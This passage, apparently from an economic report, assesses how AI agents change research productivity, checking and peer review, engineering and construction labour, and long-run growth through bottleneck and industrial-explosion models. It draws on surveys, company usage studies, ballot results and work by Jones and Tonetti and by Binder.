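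*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that covers more fields. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average, the scientists thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 50-hour week, saving seven hours means getting through about 14% more work.

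The respondents were not compared with a control group, and METR's first trial with programmers showed how unreliable such estimates can be. The seven hours are therefore best read as evidence that scientists find AI useful, and as only a rough measure of how useful it is.

Respondents probably know more reliably whether work is piling up. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI speeds up producing hypotheses more than testing them. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. Scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

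A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow faster even when it tests more of them. If a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test 8, and it now thinks of 20 and tests 10, it tests 25% more but its backlog grows five times as fast.

### Where scientists use AI

AI companies' records show what users ask for, which avoids the problem of faulty memories. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) summarises the usage study behind the field scenarios discussed earlier. The company used a language model to sort 207,049 research sessions from August and September by task. The table compares each task's share of sessions with its estimated share of research time, using figures from PyTorchKR and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026):

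| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In a separate survey of 528 scientists, respondents ranked ideas first in importance for research results and data gathering second. They use Claude least for these two tasks, relative to the time the tasks take. The low use for data gathering is easy to explain, because much of that work is physical. The low use for ideas is harder to interpret, because a scientist may get an idea during a session that the classifier labelled as analysis, and some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas.

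Use is also uneven between fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Chemistry and medicine each have a smaller share of Claude sessions than of researchers.

On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the classifier identified the right field only 83% of the time and the right task only 69%. The study covers only personal subscriptions and sessions in which somebody interacted with Claude directly. It would miss a laboratory that ran a thousand agents from a program, which is the use that matters most for the copying argument.

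OpenAI studied a smaller group in more depth. For *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free research plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.2% in the table, because OpenAI counted everyone who had sent at least three such messages, while Anthropic counted sessions. Many scientists apparently discuss ideas with AI from time to time and use it for other things most days.

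OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. They estimated that their work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The estimate was 2.83 times for writing research software and 1.35 times for managing research. At the average rate, a scientist saves seven hours by doing just under eight hours of work with AI, so the two surveys are compatible if AI greatly speeds up a small part of the week.

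The same numbers help to explain the trial's result. If agents made data analysis 2.83 times as fast, and analysis takes 27.6% of research time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.22 times. But the treated group had only 19 more regular users per hundred people than the control group, so its average output would rise by about 4%. The trial's estimate for papers was 3.5%, though the interval is so wide that some of this agreement is luck. The result is compatible with what users say about their own speed, but it suggests that a large speed-up in coding adds only modestly to finished work.

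Both companies studied people who had already chosen their products, and people who like AI are more likely to sign up. A comparison from February 2026 suggests how much this can matter. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the survey that preceded the trial, 20% of respondents used coding agents at least weekly. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* estimated from GitHub profiles that 2.1% of scientists used Claude Code. The second figure leaves out other agents and probably most private work, so the true share is likely between the two.

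Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that AI companies often choose the questions their published studies address. Anthropic has let three outside institutions design studies using its data. Company records are good evidence of which tasks scientists give to AI, but they can't show whether the resulting research was better or would have happened anyway.

### The paper that MIT disowned

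In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool for designing materials. It described a large company that had given the tool to its research teams, with 1,018 scientists in total, in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. This was once the most striking evidence on AI in research, but it came from company records that nobody else could see.

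Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's numbers should therefore not be used as evidence for or against its claims.

The paper had random assignment, counts of real products and a long follow-up, all of which the surveys lack. But readers had to take it on trust because the company was anonymous and its data were confidential. Other researchers at least know which products and institutions the newer studies cover, and Anthropic's trial had a registered plan, though outsiders can't rerun an analysis of private conversations either.

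### Choosing questions when ideas are cheap

If AI supplies more ideas than a laboratory can test, choosing between them becomes a larger part of the work. A simple model shows how much depends on doing it well. Suppose the true values of ideas follow a bell curve, and a laboratory can test only one in every n. It tests the idea that looks best. If r is the correlation between how good ideas look and how good they are, the tested idea is on average

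r × m(n)

standard deviations better than a typical one. Here m(n) is the average height of the best of n random draws from a bell curve, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Ideas per test | Weak judgment (r = 0.3) | Better judgment (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

For a laboratory with weak judgment and ten ideas for every one it can test, doubling the accuracy of its judgment helps almost as much as having a hundred times as many ideas. Extra ideas still help, so a scientist with a long backlog may be better off than one with a short backlog. But each tenfold increase in ideas helps less than the last, and a scientist whose judgment is no better than chance (r = 0) gains nothing from more ideas.

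Agrawal and colleagues expected human judgment to stay scarce for this kind of reason. But in the model, an agent that ranked experiments better than scientists do would also raise r.

### Checking by people and by machines

Scientists already spend a good deal of time checking AI output. In Liao and colleagues' data, scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and they did so more often on tasks that needed more expertise. In the accompanying survey, the most commonly named difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting output, which 45.4% of respondents cited.

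Errors are hardest to catch when the program still runs normally. 雷峰网 gives the example of a researcher who tells an agent to delete every survey respondent with missing answers. The agent can follow the instruction perfectly and print a complete table. But if the missing answers come mostly from one group, such as the poor, the remaining sample no longer represents the population, and the conclusion may be wrong.

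Experts may also check less independently than they think. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time and the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

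Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because all the options were defensible. But when a laboratory relies on a human expert to make the important decisions, the agent may in practice be making them, with the expert only approving them.

AI agents can do part of the checking. Social scientists often publish the data and code behind a paper's results in a replication package. A person may need days to run the code and compare every number with the printed tables, whereas agents can work through many packages at once. Work by Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro from September 2026, covering 4,452 replication packages, is evidence that this checking can be automated on a large scale.

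Even an imperfect checker would save a lot of labour. Suppose 5% of those 4,452 packages had a serious error, and an agent caught 90% of the errors but also raised a false alarm on 5% of the sound packages. It would flag about 200 real errors and 210 sound packages. People would then have to examine roughly 410 packages instead of 4,452, and would miss about 22 errors. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

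Replication checks suit AI agents because the paper already states the result they should reach. Agents can also confirm that a data set has the expected number of rows, or that a result holds under a different statistical model. Checking whether a variable measures what the paper says it measures is much harder to automate. Economists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to settle that, although agents might still become better at it than tired referees. The checking should also be done by a different agent from the one that did the work, since an agent that checks its own output may well repeat its mistakes.

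### Reviewing more papers

Every extra paper also needs reviewers. Suppose a paper takes 500 hours to produce and its reviews take 30 hours in total, which is a guess at a typical ratio. Reviewing then takes up about 6% of a field's research time. If agents cut production to 50 hours and researchers keep working the same hours, the field can produce 6.6 times as many papers, but reviewing takes up 38% of research time. If production were instant, output would rise at most 17.7-fold, and researchers would spend all their research time reviewing.

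Some researchers already use AI for peer review too. 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts. Margolis (2026) reports in *How scientists are using AI in 2026* that more than half of the academics in a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers use AI tools when reviewing. Many journals restrict or ban the practice.

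A reviewer who uses an agent to check statistics can spend the time saved judging whether the paper matters, but one who pastes in an agent's verdict adds little that the author's own agent could not have supplied. Journals can't easily tell how a reviewer or an author has used AI. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Nature that there is a huge gap between how often scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it, although most journals require them to.

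### Whether more papers mean more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating extra papers as a benefit. In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* they point out that the number of papers has long grown exponentially without a matching rise in progress. They compare using AI to produce papers faster with adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. More output could even slow science down if it buries new ideas or lets scientists skip the work that helps them understand a subject.

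Some social scientists seem to share the worry. In Anthropic's survey from early 2026, 88% of respondents rated AI's effect on researchers' ability to write publishable papers above 5 out of 10, but 70% were more optimistic about that than about its effect on their field as a whole. Respondents had volunteered for a study of AI tools, so the average social scientist is probably less optimistic.

The survey also found that people who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others at the same career stage and in the same discipline. However, they had not submitted more papers to journals than those others. This may be because they adopted agents too recently for their papers to reach that stage, or because agents help more with a first draft than with the long work of making a paper good enough to publish.

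Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies more to some fields than to others, depending on what each field is short of. Taxonomists with jars of unnamed species need more descriptions, and each one is useful even if hardly anyone reads it. Judging by Chu and Evans's figures, a large field whose reviewers are already overloaded gains much less from more papers. Not everyone accepts that progress has slowed relative to effort, as the study by Fort and her co-authors showed.

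Better measures would help more than further argument. In two years, for example, Anthropic could run a second round of its trial to check how many of the extra projects were finished, whether their results replicated and whether anyone had built on them.

### Whether scientists crowd into fewer topics

AI could also change which questions scientists ask. The largest study of this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, Nature, 2026), examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work.

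The difference in papers and citations has the same weakness as the comparison with early adopters in Anthropic's trial, since ambitious scientists may take up AI sooner. The narrowing of topics is small and may be due more to the availability of data than to AI itself. The study goes back to 1980, and for most of that time AI meant specialised models that needed large data sets, so researchers used them on topics where data were plentiful. An agent that can read papers and write code depends less on large data sets.

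Other findings are mixed. In a 2025 study of preprints, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more varied earlier work, including more books and newer, less-cited papers. Scientists questioned by Codreanu and colleagues reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions. A tool that fills in missing data, as AlphaFold2 did for neglected proteins, seems to widen the choice of topics, whereas one that works best where data already exist would narrow it.

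Agents could also make methods within a topic more alike. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, describe the concern that analyses by the same model may converge even when several approaches are defensible. In the trial with 50 analysts, the agents favoured randomly chosen options, so their influence averaged out. In ordinary use, an agent with a consistent preference would push all its users in the same direction. If 86% of a field's analysts followed it, their papers would agree more often than the evidence justified, and readers could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

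Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, fears that asking AI for ideas will concentrate research on the same popular subjects. So far, scientists mostly bring their own ideas. In about 23% of the messages about ideas in OpenAI's data, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. In another 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea, and in 35% they gave it a specific problem. Liao told Nature that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, or what effect they have there.

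## Engineering, construction and manufacturing

Industry depends on skilled people for repeated work as well as for new ideas, because the thousandth data centre needs almost as much wiring as the first. An engineer's design also produces nothing until somebody builds it, which takes materials, machines, a site, permits and trained workers.

The proportions of labour and equipment are hard to change once work has started. Suppose each hall of a data centre needs 100 years of electricians' labour and ten large transformers. A contractor with 500 years of labour and 30 transformers can finish three halls, and would still finish only three with twice as many electricians. So σ is close to zero on a building site. Over several years it is higher, because engineers can redesign the hall or do some of the wiring in a factory.

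### Who does the work on an electrical job

Contractors report a severe shortage of electricians, who are needed to wire the buildings where AI agents run. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, surveys construction firms every year. In its *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, more than for any other trade. Worker shortages were also the most common cause of project delays, reported by 42% of firms. Fortune (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated a shortage of 600,000 factory workers and nearly half a million construction workers.

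Fifty-five percent of the firms had raised base pay for craft workers by more than they did the year before, and hiring stayed difficult even in a year when 37% of firms cut their staff by at least 5%. These figures suggest a real shortage, although AGC lobbies for public spending on training, and some employers report a shortage when they can't find people at the wage they would like to pay.

Labour therefore seems to be a constraint, although not the only one. Only 26% of firms had no significant delays, so at least 32% had delays they did not blame on a lack of workers. Late electrical equipment had delayed projects at 29% of firms, and missing approvals or inspectors at 26%.

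Data centres make the shortage worse for everybody else. Among firms that reported on the effects of these projects, 58% saw more competition for skilled workers and 49% saw pressure on wages. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that this is raising costs for homes and other businesses.

How much of the work could agents do? The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists about 1.05 million jobs at American electrical contractors by occupation, in figures that predate much of the data-centre boom. They divide roughly like this:

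| Kind of work | Examples | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | Managers, estimators, engineers, clerks | 24% | 28% |
| Site supervision | Foremen | 7% | 9% |
| Physical work | Electricians, labourers, installers | 69% | 63% |

Agents could plausibly take over much of the desk work soon. Contractors expect AI to matter most in estimating and bidding (67%), reviewing documents and contracts (66%) and scheduling (62%), though these are expectations rather than measurements. Estimators are also scarce, and 72% of firms with openings for them had difficulty filling those jobs.

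If agents did all the desk work at no cost, contractors would save 28% of their wage bill, enough to pay for 39% more foremen and tradespeople at current wages. But there aren't yet that many trained workers to hire, and a displaced clerk would need years of training to wire switchgear. For the first few years, most of the money would probably go into higher pay, as Goolsbee found when governments spent more on scientists.

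Better planning could help sooner. If agents cut the time crews spend waiting for parts or for other trades from a fifth of the day to a tenth, the same crews would do 12.5% more work. Across the industry, that is equivalent to about 90,000 extra workers. These waiting times are invented, and a contractor would have to measure the real ones. Supervision will be harder for agents. An agent with a camera feed can answer an apprentice's questions, but somebody still has to walk the site, notice hazards such as a frayed cable, and stop the work.

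### What agents already do for engineers

Most figures on AI in engineering come from the companies that use or sell it, and independent tests can give different results, as they did in chip design. Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its AI system could lay out the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method, and in tests they published in 2023, older optimisation software often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the system's preliminary training and used too little computing power. Google has kept using the system for its own AI chips, so it presumably finds the system worthwhile, but outsiders still don't know how large the gain is.

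In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Given how much Google spends, recovering that capacity replaces a good deal of construction and requires no work from electricians.

Simulation also saves time in factory planning. BMW said in 2025 that it used to need almost four weeks of physical tests to check whether a new car would pass through its production lines without hitting anything, and that a simulation takes three days. Most of that gain comes from the simulation itself, but agents could add to it by setting up and running many more simulations.

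In all three cases a computer can score each proposal, so an agent can try thousands of them before anyone builds anything. This saves time on design but not on construction. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months to design and six to manufacture and test. If agents halve the design time, the project takes 15 months instead of 24, which is 1.6 times as fast. Running more agents would not shorten the six months of manufacturing and testing.

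### Skills that nobody writes down

Much industrial skill is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced technician may hear that a pump is about to fail, or know which machine settings to leave alone. Apprentices learn such things by working next to somebody who knows them. According to a forecast quoted in Fortune, experienced instructors are especially valuable for complicated AI infrastructure, and the age of the workforce makes the timing worse.

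Language models learn from records, so they have little access to knowledge that nobody recorded. Agents could recover some of it by interviewing workers before they retire or by comparing years of maintenance logs with later equipment failures. Movement may be easier to capture than judgment. Developers now train robots on recordings of people operating machines remotely, so people can demonstrate a skill without having to describe it. If this works for a difficult job such as joining cables, developers can copy the skill to every robot of the same type at once, whereas each human apprentice needs years to learn it. Recordings are less helpful for capturing judgment, such as a technician's decision to shut down a machine on a hunch.

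Factories also learn as organisations. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Economists call this learning by doing and usually write it as

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

where b is about 0.32 for a 20% fall per doubling. At that rate, halving the cost takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative production. A factory that has built 1,000 units and makes another 1,000 a year gets there in 7.6 years.

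If agents studied every unit so closely that b doubled, the factory's cumulative production would need to grow to only 2.9 times its starting level to halve its cost, which would take 1.9 years. This would be a very large gain, but agents still can't inspect a unit that nobody has built, and a simulation contains only the faults its designers thought of. The equation may also overstate the effect of experience, because factories usually buy better machines while they are learning.

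Agents could do more by carrying lessons between factories. EIG cites research finding that the most productive firms have been pulling further ahead of the rest. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from a series by Damon Binder, lists closing the gap between average and leading plants as one way to speed up production with existing technology. Much of that depends on whether the leading firms want to share what they know.

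### From directing workers to building robots

Overcoming a shortage of manual workers eventually requires machines that can do the physical work. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and automated factories that can build more of themselves take over. In the third, which comes much later, machines assemble products atom by atom.

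Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described this route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought. They argued that the first phase could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The number of robot factories could then double about once a year, and in the last phase doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. This last estimate is based partly on how fast living things reproduce and is by far the most speculative.

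Judging by the electrical trade, the tenfold figure looks too high, at least for construction. Even if perfect planning removed all the waiting in the example above, crews would do only 1.25 times as much work. The remaining eightfold gain would have to come from faster work, better tools, more prefabrication or many more people. AI coaching might help supply more people, since half of AGC's firms say that available candidates lack the necessary skills or licences. An untrained worker coached through a headset could do some jobs that now need a trained one, but this seems unlikely to multiply a whole trade's output by ten.

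In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder makes the case for the second phase. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and argues that it would soon do physical work too. Machines can already do skilled work under competent control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Factories have lacked cheap control because, until recently, somebody had to program every movement of an industrial arm in advance.

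The robots need not be expensive. Binder compares a humanoid robot's parts to those of a car and thinks one could cost about $30,000 if factories made as many of them as cars. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker on $30 an hour and ran day and night would do $5,040 of work a week and pay for itself in six weeks. The wage is reasonable, since electricians at American specialty contractors average $33.64 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

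The other assumptions matter more. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, also by Binder, puts the current price of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A robot that costs $200,000, works a quarter as fast as a person and runs for 80 hours a week produces $600 worth of work a week. It would take more than six years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of repairs or of the people who restart it when it gets stuck.

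Actual performance has been closer to the second example. The American company Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant, in about 1,250 hours of running time over eleven months. A single machine operating day and night would have run for about 8,000 hours in that time. The robots did one repetitive job at a fixed station. Binder's own examples of what robots can do today are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Wiring a switchboard in a half-finished building is much harder than either.

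The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. It put the total in use at 4.66 million, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number in use would double in about eight years. Binder's scenario requires much faster expansion, with robot production reaching tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI, more than thirty times the 2024 figure. The slow growth so far doesn't refute the scenario, because nearly all the robots now in use are arms that can't see or plan.

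### How fast machines could copy themselves

If robots could do every job, including building robots, the size of the workforce would no longer limit production. Binder uses input-output tables to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. In these tables, the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. He also accounts for the machinery and buildings each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. He then calculates the fastest possible growth by assuming that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

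A single-industry version shows the arithmetic. Suppose each dollar of machinery and buildings yields 90 cents of goods a year after paying for materials, and loses 10 cents to wear. Reinvesting the other 80 cents makes the stock grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in about ten months. Binder gets almost the same rate, 0.788, for the whole American economy when factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency. His results for other assumptions are less sensitive than one might expect:

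| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 American methods | Roughly a year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and their computing ten times as expensive, factories run as now | Just over two years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because an extra factory is useless without workers to staff it. Robots would remove the second obstacle. The calculation also does not require new science, whereas long-run growth in the idea production function depends on research.

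An industrial explosion would take several years to get going. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Meanwhile, investors would bid against each other for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Factories might well employ more people at first, and electricians would be even harder to hire than in 2026.

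Somebody who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair. The tables are good evidence that materials and machines would permit rapid growth, but they record how much steel goes into a crane, not whether a robot can assemble it. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

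He also considers the possibility that robots can't do everything. If people still have to handle one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone else can move to the remaining task. Both this argument and the largest gains in Jones's model assume that workers can easily switch tasks, which is doubtful. Learning to commission high-voltage equipment, for example, takes years. Retraining would eventually solve this, so it is a reason to expect a delay more than a permanent limit.

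### Ore, energy and components

As the economy grows, mines have to work poorer deposits, but this slows growth only slightly. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy. Because mining is only about 1% of output, this lowers the growth rate by about 0.02, which lengthens a doubling by roughly eight days.

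Oil is a more serious problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the recoverable reserves, and burning coal on that scale instead would do too much damage to the climate. Binder proposes switching to solar panels with batteries or to nuclear power, which gives the slower doubling time in the table. One reader objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable supply from solar power. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive.

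Construction time also slows growth. If everything else doubles in ten months, money tied up in a two-year construction project misses more than one doubling. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could plausibly build one in three to six months, and the economy he models doubles in well under two years even with delays included.

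The strongest physical objection concerns components. One reader of Binder's first post thought the manufacture of advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex, has long lead times and may not be able to expand quickly even with more money. The reader still doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that raising the industry's production can make up for longer lead times. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up.

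Those replies work for an economy that has already reorganised for growth, but they are less convincing for the first few years, when the number of lithography machines depends on a few suppliers and on engineers with extensive tacit knowledge. Binder acknowledges that his tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. An input can be a tiny share of total spending and still stop everything, as the transformers did in the data-centre example.

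### Forty votes against data centres

Some projects stop because people oppose them. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and went against the developers in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments. Voters elsewhere approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for development.

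*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that opponents worry about water, electricity, land and noise from cooling systems. Doubling the number of electricians would not reduce any of these problems, and might increase them by getting the buildings up sooner. An AI agent can draft a better permit application or help an overworked inspector read the plans, which would ease the delays that 26% of contractors attribute to government, but it can't get a data center approved where a ban is in force.

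Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, must now approve any development costing more than $450 million on part of a former car-factory site. A developer had proposed an 800-megawatt data-centre campus there at an estimated $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, had already voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres, at a time when at least one project was nearly ready for construction.

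The 40 results overstate the legal effect, because nine of them were on non-binding measures. Towns that vote on data centres are also likely to be the ones where opposition is strongest. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because if one state refuses the robots, its neighbour will make the profits instead.

Data centre developers can try to build in a neighbouring jurisdiction instead. In Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes, they may face similar opposition there, since 71% of residents polled in October favoured a temporary ban on new construction. A company that moves a project also needs a new site, grid connection and permits, and then has to find electricians willing to work there.

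## From faster research to faster economic growth

Agents could speed up research in many fields without making the economy grow much faster. National output covers everything people pay for, from software to haircuts, and some of it depends on work that hardly changes even when research speeds up.

### Spending moves to whatever improves slowly

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while factory workers now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending and labour goes to work whose productivity isn't rising. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

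Suppose people buy one haircut for every shirt, and each takes an hour of work at first. The work needed for a shirt halves every ten years, but a haircut always takes an hour:

| Year | Hours for one shirt and one haircut | Share of labour in haircuts | Growth in output per hour over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | |
| 10 | 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 30 | 1.125 | 89% | 11% |

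Shirt-making keeps improving at the same rate, but economic growth falls by two-thirds because making shirts takes up less and less of the working day. The example assumes that shirts can't replace haircuts at all, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero. If σ were 1, people would keep spending the same share of their money on each, and growth would not slow.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, was the first paper to state this argument formally for AI. In its model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. This raises machines' share of national income, but as machines multiply, what they make gets cheaper, which lowers their share. The two effects can balance, so an economy can automate for decades while growing at a steady rate. Explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both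 production and research. Otherwise, the tasks that are hardest to improve can hold growth down.

Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain both within research and across industries. Suppose thinking accounts for a third of the cost of an industry's research, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and other research inputs is 0.5. Unlimited thinking at no cost would then make that research 1.5 times as fast if nothing else changes. This would raise the industry's productivity growth from, say, 2% to 3% a year. If the industry accounts for 5% of national spending, the economy's growth rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, and the industry's share of spending would shrink as its products got cheaper.

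### What automation has contributed since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford try to measure how much these bottlenecks mattered in the past. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

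In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep getting better at the task, while people would have barely improved. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

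They apply this to total factor productivity (TFP), the economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else, such as better products. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the average yearly figures are roughly

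1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

So nearly all the growth came from machines that improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Jones and Tonetti find that if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Over those 73 years, productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%. By 2023, machines' share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42%, because their output would have become extremely cheap while the other tasks still needed people. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later TFP growth in retail and software, but only 20% in computer manufacturing.

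The estimate depends on how many tasks machines performed in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and then estimate how far firms had automated each one. According to its answers, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

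The result is sensitive to these answers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lead that the method can establish for machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the evidence for the 87%. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

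The thought experiment also holds the direction of invention fixed. If nobody could have automated new tasks after 1950, engineers would presumably have put more effort into helping people do existing tasks better. It seems well supported that automation mattered a great deal, but the 87% figure could easily change.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti's model also gives the one-time gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

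(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Half of all labour income, a rough guess at what cognitive work earns, is about a third. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
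| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than that, because those estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks. They also note that the share of American business income going to information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

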